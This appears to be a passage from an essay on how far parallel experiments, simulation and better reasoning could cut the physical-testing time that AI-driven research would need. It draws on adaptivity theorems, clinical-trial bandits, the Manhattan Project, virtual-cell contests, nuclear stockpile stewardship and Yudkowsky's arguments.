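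Parallel experiments are also harder to substitute for sequential ones when the parts of a design affect each other. Loch and colleagues repeat an example that Herbert Simon took from the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby. A safe has ten dials with 100 settings each. If it opens only when all ten are right, a burglar should expect to try about half of the 100¹⁰ combinations. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, the burglar needs only about 50 tries per dial, or 500 in all. With 100 copies of the faulty safe, the burglar could set every dial on the first copy to 0, every dial on the second to 1 and so on, and learn the whole combination in one round. No realistic number of copies would be enough if the dials didn't click.

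Engineers can sometimes run more tests at once by dividing a product into modules that they can test separately. In Loch and colleagues' model, the expected cost of testing a modular product grows more slowly than its number of parts. The cost grows in proportion to the number of parts if engineers have to settle them in order, and exponentially if every part affects every other. Biologists have less freedom to divide a cell this way, because changing one gene may alter the effects of many others.

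Testing one candidate can also tell researchers about similar ones they haven't tried. A good result for one molecule, for example, is a reason to try others like it. Erat and Kavadias (2008), in *Sequential Testing of Product Designs*, found that when designs are related in this way, the best plan has two phases. Designers first explore to learn which kinds of design do well, then look for a good enough design among the promising ones. They should stop if a result is so poor that the whole range looks hopeless, or so good that further tests are unlikely to beat it. This favours testing in sequence, because researchers who test everything at once can't use early results to choose later tests.

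### When each result decides the next experiment

Sometimes researchers can't choose the next experiment until they have the result of the last one. A chemist whose reaction fails, for example, has to know how it failed before deciding what to change. Even then, researchers can save time by preparing an experiment for each possible result, running them all at once and ignoring those that turn out to be irrelevant.

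Suppose a project needs ten experiments in a row. Each has four possible outcomes, and every outcome calls for a different next experiment. To do everything in one round, researchers would have to run the first experiment, four possible second ones, 16 possible third ones and so on:

1 + 4 + 4² + … + 4⁹ = 349,525

Only ten of these would be on the path that the results actually take. A laboratory could instead cover a few steps in each round:

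| Experiments per round | Steps covered per round | Rounds for ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 |
| 5 | 2 | 5 |
| 21 | 3 | 4 |
| 85 | 4 | 3 |
| 341 | 5 | 2 |
| 349,525 | 10 | 1 |

Some speculation of this kind can be well worth the money. A laboratory that can run 341 experiments per round covers five steps at a time and finishes in a fifth of the time. But each further step per round takes about four times the capacity, so the number of steps per round grows only with the logarithm of capacity. Covering ten steps per round instead of five takes about a thousand times as many experiments.

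*Sharp Two-Round Adaptivity and Round Hierarchies for Semantic Regular Expressions* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for one family of branching problems, no plan can improve on this logarithmic growth in rounds. The paper studies text searches in which a computer has to ask a person or a language model yes-or-no questions, such as whether a phrase names a city. In the branching family, each pair of answers determines which questions matter next. If *E* questions could matter and the computer can ask at most *B* per round, the number of rounds needed is roughly proportional to log E / log(B + 1). The proof assumes that no answer gives any clue to another and that the computer must always be right.

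Researchers who can predict results don't need to cover every branch. Suppose they predict each outcome correctly 80 per cent of the time. In every round they run the next experiment together with the nine that would follow if all their predictions came true. On average, about 4.5 of the ten turn out to be the right ones:

1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + … + 0.8⁹ ≈ 4.5

Covering five steps with certainty would take 341 experiments. If the predictions are right only half the time, the average falls to about two steps. Computer processors use this method, called speculative execution, when they start on the instructions likely to come next and discard the work if the guess was wrong. *Lower Bounds for Parallel Diffusion Sampling* (Kou and Wang, 2026) mentions it as one way to speed up diffusion models, which generate images and other data by removing noise step by step.

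The figure of 349,525 also assumes that every different history leads to a different experiment. Often many histories lead to the same place. Suppose that at each of the ten steps a material can be in one of only four states, and that what happens next depends only on its present state. Researchers who know its starting state could run one test for the first step and four for each of the other nine, or 37 in all, and then trace the path through the results. Huseynzade (2025), in *An Exact Rounds-versus-Queries Trade-off for Pointer Chasing*, proved that this is the minimum for any fixed method that has to be right in every case. With *k* steps, *m* states and *d* rounds, the minimum is

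(k − d)m + d

Each round saved therefore costs *m* − 1 extra tests, or just three in this example.

This shortcut works only if researchers can make all four states at the start. Speculation doesn't work when the next experiment needs a physical product of the last one. A biologist who selects the fastest-growing bacteria in every generation can't begin with the tenth generation, even if a computer has predicted exactly what it will be like.

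### Theorems about limited rounds

Computer scientists call the freedom to choose new questions based on earlier answers *adaptivity*, and they measure it in rounds. Their theorems usually allow a "polynomial" number of questions per round, meaning a fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. That number can be very large, but it is far too small to cover every combination.

Adding a second round can greatly reduce the number of questions needed. Li and colleagues constructed problems in which a million questions might matter. Someone who has to send all the questions at once must ask all million. With two rounds, 24 are enough, and a third round would not lower that number. The first 23 answers either solve the problem or identify the one remaining question that needs to be asked.

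Clinical trials are the main motivation for work on *batched bandits*. In a bandit problem, someone repeatedly chooses between options with unknown rewards. Perchet, Rigollet and colleagues (2015), in *Batched Bandit Problems*, considered two treatments and *T* patients. Doctors treat the patients in *M* batches and see the results of each batch before they begin the next. The doctors want to keep the *regret* small, which is the total benefit that patients lose by receiving the worse treatment.

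If doctors could learn from each patient before treating the next, the best regret they could guarantee would grow as √T. With *M* batches, leaving out logarithmic factors, it grows as

T^(1 / (2 − 2^(1−M)))

For 10,000 patients, this expression is about 464 with two batches, 193 with three and 136 with four, compared with 100 for learning after every patient. The number of batches needed to come close to the best guarantee grows only as log log T, which is about four for 10,000 patients. Few are needed because a small first batch is enough to detect a large difference between the treatments, while a small difference does each patient little harm, so detecting it can wait for a larger batch. The methods of Perchet and colleagues also worked well with very few batches on simulated data and on data from a real trial.

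The guarantee covers the worst case. To get the lowest regret for each particular difference between the treatments, doctors need about log T batches, or roughly ten for 10,000 patients. *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem* (2019) extends both results to more than two treatments. The results are encouraging for anyone who can run many tests at once but must wait a long time for each, but they assume that the treatments already exist and that patients respond independently.

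Choosing a good *set* of things takes more rounds. Suppose we want to place *k* sensors among *n* possible sites, and each added sensor contributes less as the set grows because it partly repeats what the others measure. A value with such diminishing returns is called *submodular*. The standard method adds the best remaining sensor one at a time, so it needs *k* rounds. Balkanski and Singer (2018), in *The Adaptive Complexity of Maximizing a Submodular Function*, found a method that needs only about log *n* rounds. Each round evaluates many random groups, then either adds a good group or discards sites that contribute little. With a million sites, log *n* is about 20, though the number of rounds also depends on constants. The method guarantees close to a third of the best possible value. They also proved that with many fewer rounds, no method can guarantee more than a small fraction of the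 best value, even with a polynomial number of evaluations per round.

*Submodular Maximization with Nearly-optimal Approximation and Adaptivity in Nearly-linear Time* (Ene and Nguyễn, 2018) raised the guarantee to almost 63 per cent, with the number of rounds still growing as log n. No practical method can guarantee more than 63 per cent, however many rounds it uses. *A Polynomial Lower Bound on Adaptive Complexity of Submodular Maximization* (Li, Liu and Vondrák, 2020) showed that coming within ε of this limit takes at least about 1/ε rounds, as long as ε isn't too small. Coming within one percentage point would therefore take at least about five times as many rounds as the minimum for coming within five.

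For some problems, extra capacity hardly helps. One example is finding the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface that may have sharp creases, in a space with *d* dimensions, when each query gives the height and slope at one point. Stepping downhill with one query per round gets within ε of the lowest height in about 1/ε² rounds. Bubeck, Jiang and colleagues (2019) proved in *Complexity of Highly Parallel Non-Smooth Convex Optimization* that even a polynomial number of queries per round gives no significant improvement until the search has run for about √d rounds. In a million dimensions that is 1,000 rounds, although logarithmic factors in the theorem lower the figure considerably.

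The idea behind the proof comes from the mathematician Arkadi Nemirovski, whose 1994 construction gives a weaker limit of about d^(1/3) rounds. *Parallelization does not Accelerate Convex Optimization* (Balkanski, 2018) sets out the same limit and credits Nemirovski. The construction hides a series of random directions in the surface, and the slope at any point reveals at most the next one. In a space with very many dimensions, almost any point that a searcher picks without knowing a direction lies nearly at right angles to it, so even a huge batch of guesses will almost never find the direction after next. *Lower Bounds for Parallel and Randomized Convex Optimization* (2018) extends such limits to other ways of measuring distance and to some smoother surfaces.

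Parallel queries do help when the searcher wants a very accurate answer. A method by Bubeck and colleagues needs about d^(1/3)/ε^(2/3) rounds. In a million dimensions with ε = 0.0001, that is about 46,000 rounds, while the best method that makes one query at a time needs millions, again leaving out constants and logarithmic factors.

Kou and Wang found a similar obstacle in diffusion models. These models generate data by removing noise in many steps. Each step queries a neural network for the direction to move, and each query normally depends on the previous output. Kou and Wang proved that for some kinds of data with *d* dimensions, any method needs at least about *d*^(1/3) rounds of queries, even with polynomially many queries per round. For a million dimensions, that is about 100 rounds, before logarithmic factors. The result assumes that the network is accurate only on average, so its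 output can be misleading at unusual points.

These lower limits describe the hardest problems mathematicians could construct. A real search for a drug or a material may be much easier, and no theorem shows how often laboratory problems have a series of hidden directions. But the limits do rule out a general guarantee that running enough experiments at once can replace running them in sequence.

### Backing several routes at once

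Researchers can also pursue whole approaches side by side. Loch and colleagues trace this idea to the economist Richard Nelson's 1961 analysis of parallel research and development. Nelson argued that when nobody can tell which of several designs will be best, starting more than one can save money as well as time. The early stages of development are usually cheap compared with the later ones, and a sponsor can learn a great deal from them about a design's prospects. The sponsor can therefore start several projects and drop the weaker ones before the expensive stages begin.

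Trying several routes at once can save only a limited amount of time. Suppose each route takes between one and five years, with every length equally likely and independent of the others. A single route takes three years on average. The fastest of five takes about 20 months on average and the fastest of 100 just over a year, but no number of routes brings the time below one year. The routes also have to be different, because if they all rest on the same false assumption, they will all fail. This could be a problem for a thousand instances of one AI model, which may tend to try the same ideas.

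The Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb in the Second World War, is a famous example of parallel routes. In May 1942 its scientific leaders compared five ways to make the material for a bomb. Three separated the rare isotope uranium-235 from ordinary uranium, using centrifuges, diffusion of a gas through barriers, or electromagnets. The other two used different kinds of reactor to make plutonium. The leaders couldn't tell which would work first and feared that Germany was ahead, so they recommended pursuing all five. In the terms used by Loch and colleagues, the cost of delay was high enough to justify very expensive tests.

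The project dropped centrifuges later that year and added another separation method, thermal diffusion, in 1944. None of the uranium plants did the whole job alone in time. In 1945 engineers used them in series, sending slightly enriched uranium from the thermal plant to the gaseous diffusion plant and then to the electromagnetic one. The two largest uranium plants cost about $1 billion, roughly half of what the project spent by the end of 1945. The uranium bomb and the plutonium bomb were both ready that summer, so either route alone might have taken about as long, though nobody could have known that in 1942.

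Each route still involved waits that no other route could remove. Physicists at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, had planned to set off the plutonium bomb by firing one piece of plutonium into another, as in a gun. In 1944 they measured the first samples of plutonium from a reactor and found that the plutonium released too many stray neutrons for this design to work. They couldn't have measured this much earlier, because no reactor had produced any plutonium until then. But since 1943 a small group at the laboratory had been studying another design, which used explosives to crush a ball of plutonium. When the gun design failed, the laboratory moved most of its effort to this second design and tested it successfully in July 1945.

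## How much physical testing can simulation replace?

When scientists already know the relevant facts, they can sometimes use a simulation to answer a question without waiting for a physical test. But the physicists at Los Alamos couldn't have used a computer simulation to discover the problem with reactor plutonium in 1943, because nobody had yet measured how many stray neutrons it gives off.

A simulation saves time if it meets three conditions. Its makers must know the rules of the real process well enough, either as equations or as patterns learned from past measurements. The simulation must run faster than the process it imitates. Someone must have compared its results with reality, so users know how large its errors are and where they occur.

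A good simulator can save time in three ways. It can shorten a round by replacing a slow test, and it can reduce the number of rounds by ruling out bad candidates before anyone tests them. It can also predict the result of an experiment that is still running, so researchers can start the next one early.

### Filtering candidates

Suppose a laboratory has 10,000 candidate molecules, of which 10 work. A simulator correctly classifies 90 per cent of the molecules that work and 90 per cent of those that don't. It passes 9 of the 10 working molecules and 999 of the 9,990 others, so the laboratory has to test 1,008 molecules instead of 10,000 and misses one that works.

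The time saved depends on how many molecules the laboratory can test at once. If it can test 100 in each three-week round, the full search takes 100 rounds, or 300 weeks, and the filtered search takes 11 rounds, or 33 weeks. If it can test all 10,000 at once, both searches take three weeks, and the simulator saves money but no time.

Fewer than 1 per cent of the molecules that pass the filter work, because there were 999 bad molecules for every good one to begin with. Rejecting more of the bad ones would be the most useful improvement. If the simulator recognised 99 per cent of them, only about 109 molecules would be left to test. Adding a second simulator with the same 90 per cent accuracy would reject as many bad molecules if its errors were independent of the first one's, but it would lose another good molecule. If both simulators relied on the same false assumption, the second would let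 through many of the same bad molecules as the first.

Simulator errors matter more when an AI searches for the design with the highest simulated score. Out of a million designs, the top few will tend to be ones that the simulator overrates. In some early experiments, simulated evolution produced creatures that moved by exploiting errors in the physics software, which no real animal could do. A large AI workforce can search far more designs than people can, so it needs a more accurate simulator.

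### Predictive validity

Most tests of a drug candidate give a score, and researchers keep the candidates with the best scores. Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, define a test's *predictive validity* as the correlation between its scores and the outcome that matters, such as success in human trials. A correlation of 1 means the test ranks candidates perfectly, and 0 means its scores are useless. The definition applies to tests in cell cultures, mice and computer models.

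In their mathematical model, the test score *Y* and the real outcome *R* follow bell curves with correlation ρ. Researchers keep every candidate whose score is at least y, and a candidate is good if its outcome is at least r. The chance that a kept candidate is good is

P(R ≥ r and Y ≥ y) / P(Y ≥ y)

If 1 per cent of all candidates are good, the formula gives these results:

| Correlation with the real outcome | Good candidates when keeping the best 1 in 1,000 | Good candidates when keeping the best 1 in 10,000 |
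|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| 0.4 | 14% | 21% |
| 0.5 | 23% | 34% |
| 0.8 | 72% | 91% |

A laboratory that screens ten times as many candidates can be ten times as selective. At a correlation of 0.4, this raises the share of good candidates among those it selects from 14 to 21 per cent. A test with a correlation of 0.5 reaches 23 per cent without any extra screening. At a correlation of 0.1, screening ten times as many candidates barely raises the share. Scannell and Bosley found that a change of 0.1 in the correlation can offset a tenfold, or sometimes a hundredfold, change in the number of candidates tested.

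They also compared one good test with several weaker ones in a row. One candidate in ten was good, and each test passed the top tenth. A single test with a correlation of 0.9 with the real outcome needed 14 candidates for each good one it found. Two tests with correlations of 0.7 needed 33, and three with correlations of 0.6 needed 70. Adding a test can make the final selection worse if it mostly repeats an earlier test and barely predicts the real outcome.

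Scannell and Bosley wanted to explain why the cost of developing a new drug, adjusted for inflation, rose nearly a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010 while laboratory tools improved enormously. In the 1980s and 1990s alone, the number of drug-like molecules a chemist could make in a year grew perhaps 800-fold. They hypothesize that the best tests led to good treatments and so were no longer needed, which left researchers with the diseases whose tests predict poorly. Their model shows that this could explain the rise in cost, but doesn't prove that it did. Stricter regulators and competition from older drugs also make success rarer.

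Using AI to simulate a thousand times more candidates helps little if the simulator predicts poorly. Improving the simulator helps much more, but researchers can only measure how well its predictions correlate with success in patients by waiting for trials to finish.

### Robots and computer chips

Robot control is one of the clearest successes for simulation. Engineers know the laws of motion, and a graphics processor can simulate thousands of robots at once. In 2021, researchers at ETH Zurich and Nvidia trained a controller for a four-legged robot to walk on flat ground in under four minutes and on rough ground in about 20 minutes. The controller then worked on the real robot. By late 2025, Seo and colleagues could train controllers for humanoid robots in 15 minutes on one graphics card.

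To make a controller work outside the simulator, engineers vary the simulated friction, weight and motor delays during training, so that the real robot's properties are likely to fall within the range the controller was trained on. They can also measure the simulator's errors and correct them. A University of Zurich team did this for a racing drone, using recordings of real flights to adjust the simulator. In 2023 the drone won 15 of 25 races against three human champions.

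Simulation has worked less well for handling objects, because friction and contact between surfaces are hard to model. In 2019 OpenAI trained a robotic hand to turn a Rubik's cube, using the equivalent of about 13,000 years of simulated practice. The real hand finished 60 per cent of moderately scrambled cubes and 20 per cent of the hardest ones.

Chip designers also know the rules they need, since they specify a chip's logic themselves. They find most of a chip's mistakes by simulating it heavily before they order it. Even so, in a 2024 industry survey by Siemens and the Wilson Research Group, only 14 per cent of custom chip projects had a first version ready for production, down from 24 per cent in 2022. The rest needed at least one redesign, and making a new version usually takes months.

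Simulation can't replace all physical testing of chips, partly because it is slow. A chip running at two gigahertz goes through two billion cycles in a second. A software simulation of a whole large chip may run about 100 cycles a second, so it would need almost eight months to cover that second. Special hardware called an emulator can run about a million cycles a second and would need 33 minutes. Neither can try every combination of inputs and internal states, and a logic simulation leaves out some effects of heat, electrical noise and manufacturing.

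The survey counts a project as needing a redesign even if its first chip mostly worked, so the 14 per cent figure understates what simulation achieves. Without simulation, engineers would have to manufacture a chip to find each batch of errors, and a project might take dozens of rounds instead of two or three. AI instances could write more tests and prove more of a design correct without waiting for a chip to be manufactured, but they would still need to wait for one to find errors that the simulation leaves out.

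### Proteins and molecules

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and finding that shape in a laboratory can take months or years. AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, predicts many shapes in minutes. DeepMind had predicted more than 200 million shapes by July 2022, according to Codon's early 2023 essay *AI for Science*.

AlphaFold predicts protein structures from patterns it learned in known structures, without simulating the folding. DeepMind had good training data, with roughly 170,000 structures that scientists had measured over about 50 years. It also had an independent check, because it entered AlphaFold in a contest to predict structures that the organisers had not yet released.

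AlphaFold's early versions were much weaker at questions outside the data they were trained on. Codon notes that using their predicted structures to work out how proteins interact with other molecules, such as antibiotics, was no better than chance. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, can predict many such interactions, but DeepMind also trained it on measured structures of proteins bound to other molecules. Laboratories still check important predictions. Terwilliger and colleagues compared AlphaFold's structures with X-ray data in 2023 and found serious errors in about a tenth of its most confident predictions.

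*Molecular dynamics* calculates the forces on every atom, moves the atoms a tiny distance, and repeats. The physics is fairly well understood, but each step covers only about two millionths of a billionth of a second and depends on the step before. One graphics processor can simulate a small protein in water for about a microsecond per day. Anton 3, a supercomputer built for this purpose, can simulate 100 microseconds or more per day.

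| Real duration | Time on a graphics processor | Time on Anton 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 microsecond | 1 day | about 15 minutes |
| 1 millisecond | 2.7 years | 10 days |
| 1 second | 2,700 years | 27 years |

Even the fastest machine simulates a small protein almost a billion times slower than reality, so simulating one for the 20 minutes that *E. coli* takes to divide would take over 30,000 years. Simulation is still useful for very fast events and for details that no instrument can detect. Researchers can also run many short simulations at once and combine them, but simulation can't replace an experiment on a slow process.

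AI can sometimes avoid a slow simulation by learning from the results of earlier ones. Microsoft's BioEmu, published in 2025, learned from molecular dynamics simulations covering more than 200 milliseconds of simulated time, along with laboratory measurements. It can generate thousands of a protein's likely shapes in an hour on one graphics processor. It predicts which shapes occur and how often, but not the order in which the protein moves between them.

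### Virtual cells

A virtual cell is much harder to build, because nobody has a complete set of rules for a cell. Most current models only try to predict how turning down one gene in a given cell will change the activity of all the others.

For several years, models often predicted the effects of gene perturbations no better than simple methods did. Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested five large models trained on cell data and two other deep learning models, and none beat the simple methods. In *Systema*, a comparison on ten datasets, predicting the average response did about as well as three established methods.

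Whether deep learning beats simpler methods depends partly on what researchers measure. According to *VCBench* (2026), simple methods can match or beat complex ones in some settings, while measures that focus on gene-specific effects can favour deep learning. *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, a 2026 review, treats the question as open.

The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, runs an annual contest to test whether models can replace real experiments. In 2025 it gave teams data on how turning down certain genes affected one type of human stem cell, and asked them to predict the effects of turning down other genes in the same cells. More than 1,200 teams submitted results. Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* reports that the models still didn't consistently beat simple methods on every measure. Almost all did worse than a simple method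 at predicting the exact activity of each gene, although they had improved at identifying which genes would change.

The 2026 contest was harder. According to Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026), teams had to predict responses in six cell lines for which they had data only from untreated cells. This task is closer to what biologists need, since some human cells are rare or won't grow in a dish.

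The organisers scored entries on a scale where 0 means predicting the same average response for every gene and 1 means doing as well as a repeat of the real experiment. The median score in the preliminary phase was 0.071. The DNA-sequencing company Illumina won the final with 0.4399, and the second team scored 0.3348, according to DeepTech's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026). The best model was well ahead of the simple average but less than halfway to matching a repeat experiment.

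The leading teams also relied heavily on experiments that others had already done. Of the 300 genes in the contest, 298 appeared in public data from two other human cell lines. The top five teams started with real responses from such data and adjusted them to fit the new cells. Illumina (2026) credits its Billion Cell Atlas, a very large collection of such experiments. The second-placed team, two independent researchers, had no laboratory and combined 222 public datasets.

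DeepTech also describes the best models' errors. When researchers turn down the same gene in different cell lines, the measured responses have a similarity of 0.55. The top ten models predicted similarities of 0.77 to 0.89, so they missed much of what makes each cell line different. A typical real experiment changed the activity of 22 to 44 genes, while Illumina's model typically predicted changes in about 500.

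Google DeepMind's CellGemma, released in December 2026, does better than the simple average by focusing on how each response differs from that average. *Predicting Transcriptional Responses to Diverse Perturbations with CellGemma* (Wang, Mahmoudieh and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model recovered 49 per cent of the signal that any model could predict, compared with 33 per cent for the average and 31 per cent for the best earlier model of similar scope.

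The researchers then used CellGemma to look for drugs that would make thyroid cancer cells display more of a protein called GPNMB, so that engineered immune cells could recognise and kill them. The model screened 15,000 compounds virtually, and the team tested promising ones on real cells. Some raised the amount of GPNMB and helped the immune cells kill the cancer, though the effects differed between cell lines. The simulation reduced the number of compounds that needed testing, but the researchers still had to grow cells to find out which ones worked.

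### Collecting the data first

A good virtual cell would save researchers many experiments, but they need to run a great many experiments to build one. McCarty argues that computation alone can't produce a virtual cell, because scientists don't yet know enough about how cells work. For example, they often can't predict whether *E. coli* will make a working protein from a plant gene, so they have to test it.

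People usually reply that researchers need to collect the data only once and can then use the simulator many times. Suppose collecting the data takes a year, and the simulator then saves 20 weeks on each project. A laboratory that does one project after another will have saved time overall by the end of the third, and if the data are public, every other laboratory saves 20 weeks per project too. But a single urgent project that had to wait for the data would finish 32 weeks later than it would without the simulator.

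Collecting the data can also be quicker than running the experiments the data later replace. In a survey that turns down every gene in a cell, researchers don't need to see one result before choosing the next gene, so a large laboratory can do much of the survey in one round.

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) takes the reply further, arguing that AI systems could develop better learning methods entirely on computers and would then need much less data from the physical world. A trained model often fails outside its training data, but the method by which it learned may work almost anywhere. AlphaZero mastered both chess and Go with the same learning method, even though a network trained on chess can't play Go. Realistic simulations of a job could further reduce the real-world data needed. Forethought estimates that, for many jobs, 1,000 people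 wearing cameras could record 300 years of experience in four months.

This argument is strong for work people already do, because there is plenty of it to record, but weaker for experiments nobody has done. A better learning method might need only 100 examples of how an unfamiliar type of cell responds to drugs, instead of 10,000, but someone still has to grow the cells and wait for those 100 results.

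A simulator may also need more than one round of physical testing, because users often discover its errors only after they start relying on it. *Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from the 2026 contest, in which the team's AI agents spent 34 days looking for better prediction methods. The contest allowed only two official scores a day, so the agents built their own substitute for the official test and used it to judge 4,550 experiments.

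At first, the substitute's scores had a correlation of only 0.24 with the official ones and were about three times too high. The agents switched to a different set of test cells, and the correlation rose to 0.79. About two weeks later, an entry whose official score had improved got a worse score on the substitute. The agents traced the problem to the test cells, which laboratories had measured in much more detail than the cells in the contest. After they corrected this, the correlation reached 0.88.

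The agents needed real results to find these errors, but they used only 47 official scores in the whole campaign. Those scores came back quickly because the Arc Institute had already done the laboratory work. If the agents had needed a new three-week experiment for every two scores, they would have waited at least 72 weeks.

### Nuclear weapons without nuclear tests

The United States carried out 1,054 nuclear tests between July 1945 and September 1992. After the tests stopped, Congress set up a programme called *stockpile stewardship* to keep the existing weapons reliable without exploding any. Since then, the directors of the national weapons laboratories have judged the condition of the weapons every year, relying heavily on some of the world's fastest supercomputers.

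Before the laboratories trust a simulation, they check that it reproduces the results of old tests. They also collect new physical data. In one kind of experiment, explosives compress plutonium without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. X-ray machines photograph mock weapon parts as they implode, and lasers create some of the temperatures and pressures of a nuclear explosion.

Ageing was particularly hard to study because nobody had any plutonium made before the 1940s. Scientists added a faster-decaying type of plutonium to samples so that they built up radiation damage more than ten times as quickly as normal. This gave them data on decades of ageing within a few years, and in 2006 the laboratories concluded that the plutonium in most weapons should last at least 85 years.

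Stewardship shows that simulation can replace full tests even for something as complicated as a nuclear weapon. But it started with nearly five decades of test results, and its main task was to maintain designs that had already worked. A country without such a record could buy similar computers and still have much less reason to trust the results. The lack of a record matters less for a simple design. The United States dropped its first uranium bomb without a full test because the gun design was so simple, but it tested the more complicated plutonium design before using it.

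Even the American nuclear weapons laboratories can't say exactly how reliable their simulations are. They can check each part of a calculation against old tests and new experiments, but they haven't been able to compare a new prediction with a full nuclear explosion since 1992.

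## Could a better reasoner manage with fewer experiments?

American weapons laboratories could stop testing partly because they kept learning from tests they had already done. A very capable AI might similarly need fewer experiments in other fields, by learning more from old data and choosing new experiments better. This approach has a mathematical limit, but human scientists may be far from it.

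### How much one experiment can reveal

An experiment with *k* distinguishable outcomes yields at most log₂ *k* bits of information, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. A series of *m* such experiments can turn out in at most *k*^*m* ways. To tell *N* hypotheses apart, researchers need a different series of results for each, so *k*^*m* must be at least *N*. This gives

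m ≥ log N / log k

Better reasoning can reduce the number of experiments needed, but only up to a point, as an old puzzle shows. Twelve coins look alike, but one is slightly heavier or lighter than the rest, and someone with a balance scale has to find it and determine whether it is heavier or lighter. There are 24 possibilities. Each weighing has three outcomes, so two weighings can distinguish only nine cases, and no amount of reasoning can guarantee an answer in two. Three weighings can distinguish 27 cases and are in fact enough, starting with four coins against four so that all three outcomes are equally likely. A less careful person who compares the coins in pairs may need seven.

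Fewer experiments are needed at minimum when each one can give more distinct results. Telling a million hypotheses apart takes at least 20 yes-or-no experiments, but the minimum is two if each experiment can give a thousand different readings. A precise instrument can therefore save as many rounds of experiments as running a large batch of crude tests at once.

In practice, experiments yield less information than the maximum. A modern instrument can measure the activity of about 20,000 genes at once, but many genes rise and fall together, so the result contains much less information than 20,000 independent readings would. A yes-or-no test that is wrong 10 per cent of the time yields only about 0.53 bits, so researchers need about twice as many tests as they would if the test were always right.

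Researchers can also start with fewer hypotheses. If someone works out that old data already contradict all but 1,000 of the million, the minimum falls from 20 yes-or-no experiments to 10.

### How efficient are human researchers?

Nobody knows how close science as a whole comes to this limit, but chemists have compared themselves with software on one common task, finding the reaction conditions that give the highest yield. *Synergizing chemical and AI communities for advancing laboratories of the future* (2025) describes a game in which 50 expert chemists could choose five experiments per simulated workday for up to 20 days. A program called EDBO, released in 2021, also played 50 times and found the best conditions every time. Many of the chemists stopped early because they thought they had found them.

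EDBO uses a fairly simple method. It fits a statistical model to the results so far, then picks experiments for which the model predicts a high yield or its prediction is very uncertain. If that is enough to beat experts, the experts were probably well short of the limit on how efficiently experiments can be chosen.

*ChemBOMAS* (2025) reports a larger gap in a real laboratory. A system that combined this kind of optimizer with language models reached a yield of 90 per cent in its first round and 96 per cent in its second, while a chemist who changed one variable at a time reached 15 per cent. The comparison covered only one reaction, and changing one variable at a time is a poor method when the variables affect each other.

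### The case for needing far fewer

These programs choose among options that people have listed. Yudkowsky expects a superintelligence to go much further and work out the laws of nature from a handful of observations.

In Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008), the stars begin to flicker and send Earth one bit per second for about seven weeks. The message turns out to be a picture, and another arrives every ten years. After studying a few of them, people have worked out much of the physics of the senders' universe, while hardly any time has passed for the senders.

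Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein used evidence very inefficiently. He claims that a superintelligence using a webcam to watch an apple fall would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis. It would need three frames to see that the apple is accelerating, since two can show only that it is moving.

Yudkowsky accepts the information limit but argues that it allows far more than people assume. The arithmetic supports this. About 300 bits are enough to pick out one hypothesis from more candidates than there are atoms in the observable universe. A single small black-and-white webcam image contains over two million bits before compression.

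Yudkowsky and Soares make the argument more practical in *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*. They list several things a fast reasoner could do instead of waiting for a slow test:

- find the answer in data that someone has already collected
- find a faster test that is just as reliable, or run many quick, less reliable tests in parallel
- test many things in one experiment and untangle the results afterwards
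- build equipment that runs experiments faster, such as a bacterium that makes every drug on a list, so that a laboratory has to fill only one order
- build a device that works whichever of its ten best guesses is true, and skip the test

People already manage with fewer experiments when each one is expensive. Programmers run half-finished software to see what breaks, while engineers who build space probes take great care to get everything right before launch.

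Statisticians have been testing many factors at once since the 1920s. If seven factors might each raise or lower a yield, eight well-chosen experiments can measure all seven effects as precisely as 32 experiments that change one factor at a time. But if the factors alter each other's effects, the eight results can't separate the effects, and researchers need more experiments.

A device that works either way also has its limits. In 1977 engineers launched a GPS test satellite whose atomic clock had a relativity correction they could switch on from the ground. They left it off for about 20 days, saw the clock run fast by almost exactly the predicted amount, and switched it on. Yudkowsky and Soares also use GPS as an example, but they describe the satellites as having two clocks, only one of them corrected for relativity. Preparing for both outcomes was easy because there were only two and the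 engineers knew what they were. A device with ten independent yes-or-no uncertainties would have to handle 1,024 combinations, and engineers can't prepare for possibilities they haven't thought of.

### General relativity

Yudkowsky and Soares's main historical example is general relativity. They write that eight years passed before astronomers tested it on new data, during the solar eclipse of 29 May 1919, and that the wait didn't delay any real progress. In their view, careful thinkers could already tell that the theory was right because it explained a long-standing puzzle about Mercury. The planet's closest point to the Sun moves by about 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory predicts (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree).

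The eight years must be counted from 1911, when Einstein's theory was unfinished and his prediction for how far the Sun bends starlight was half the correct value. German astronomers went to Crimea to measure the bending during an eclipse in August 1914, but the First World War broke out and Russia interned them. Einstein finished the theory in November 1915 and corrected the prediction before anyone had measured the bending. This makes the example stronger, because he found the error by reasoning rather than by experiment.

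But Einstein could do this partly because astronomers had already done the waiting. They had been timing Mercury's passages across the Sun since the 17th century and did not notice the discrepancy until 1859. An equally brilliant physicist without those records would have had no reason to think Newton was wrong about Mercury.

Yudkowsky and Soares add that a civilisation with spacecraft could have tested general relativity in less than a day by comparing clocks on satellites. That is true, but the civilisation would first have had to build the spacecraft. In 1960 physicists at Harvard tested one of the theory's predictions without an eclipse or a satellite, using gamma rays in a tower about 22 metres high. Their method relied on an effect that Rudolf Mössbauer had discovered only a few years earlier.

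### The Human Genome Project

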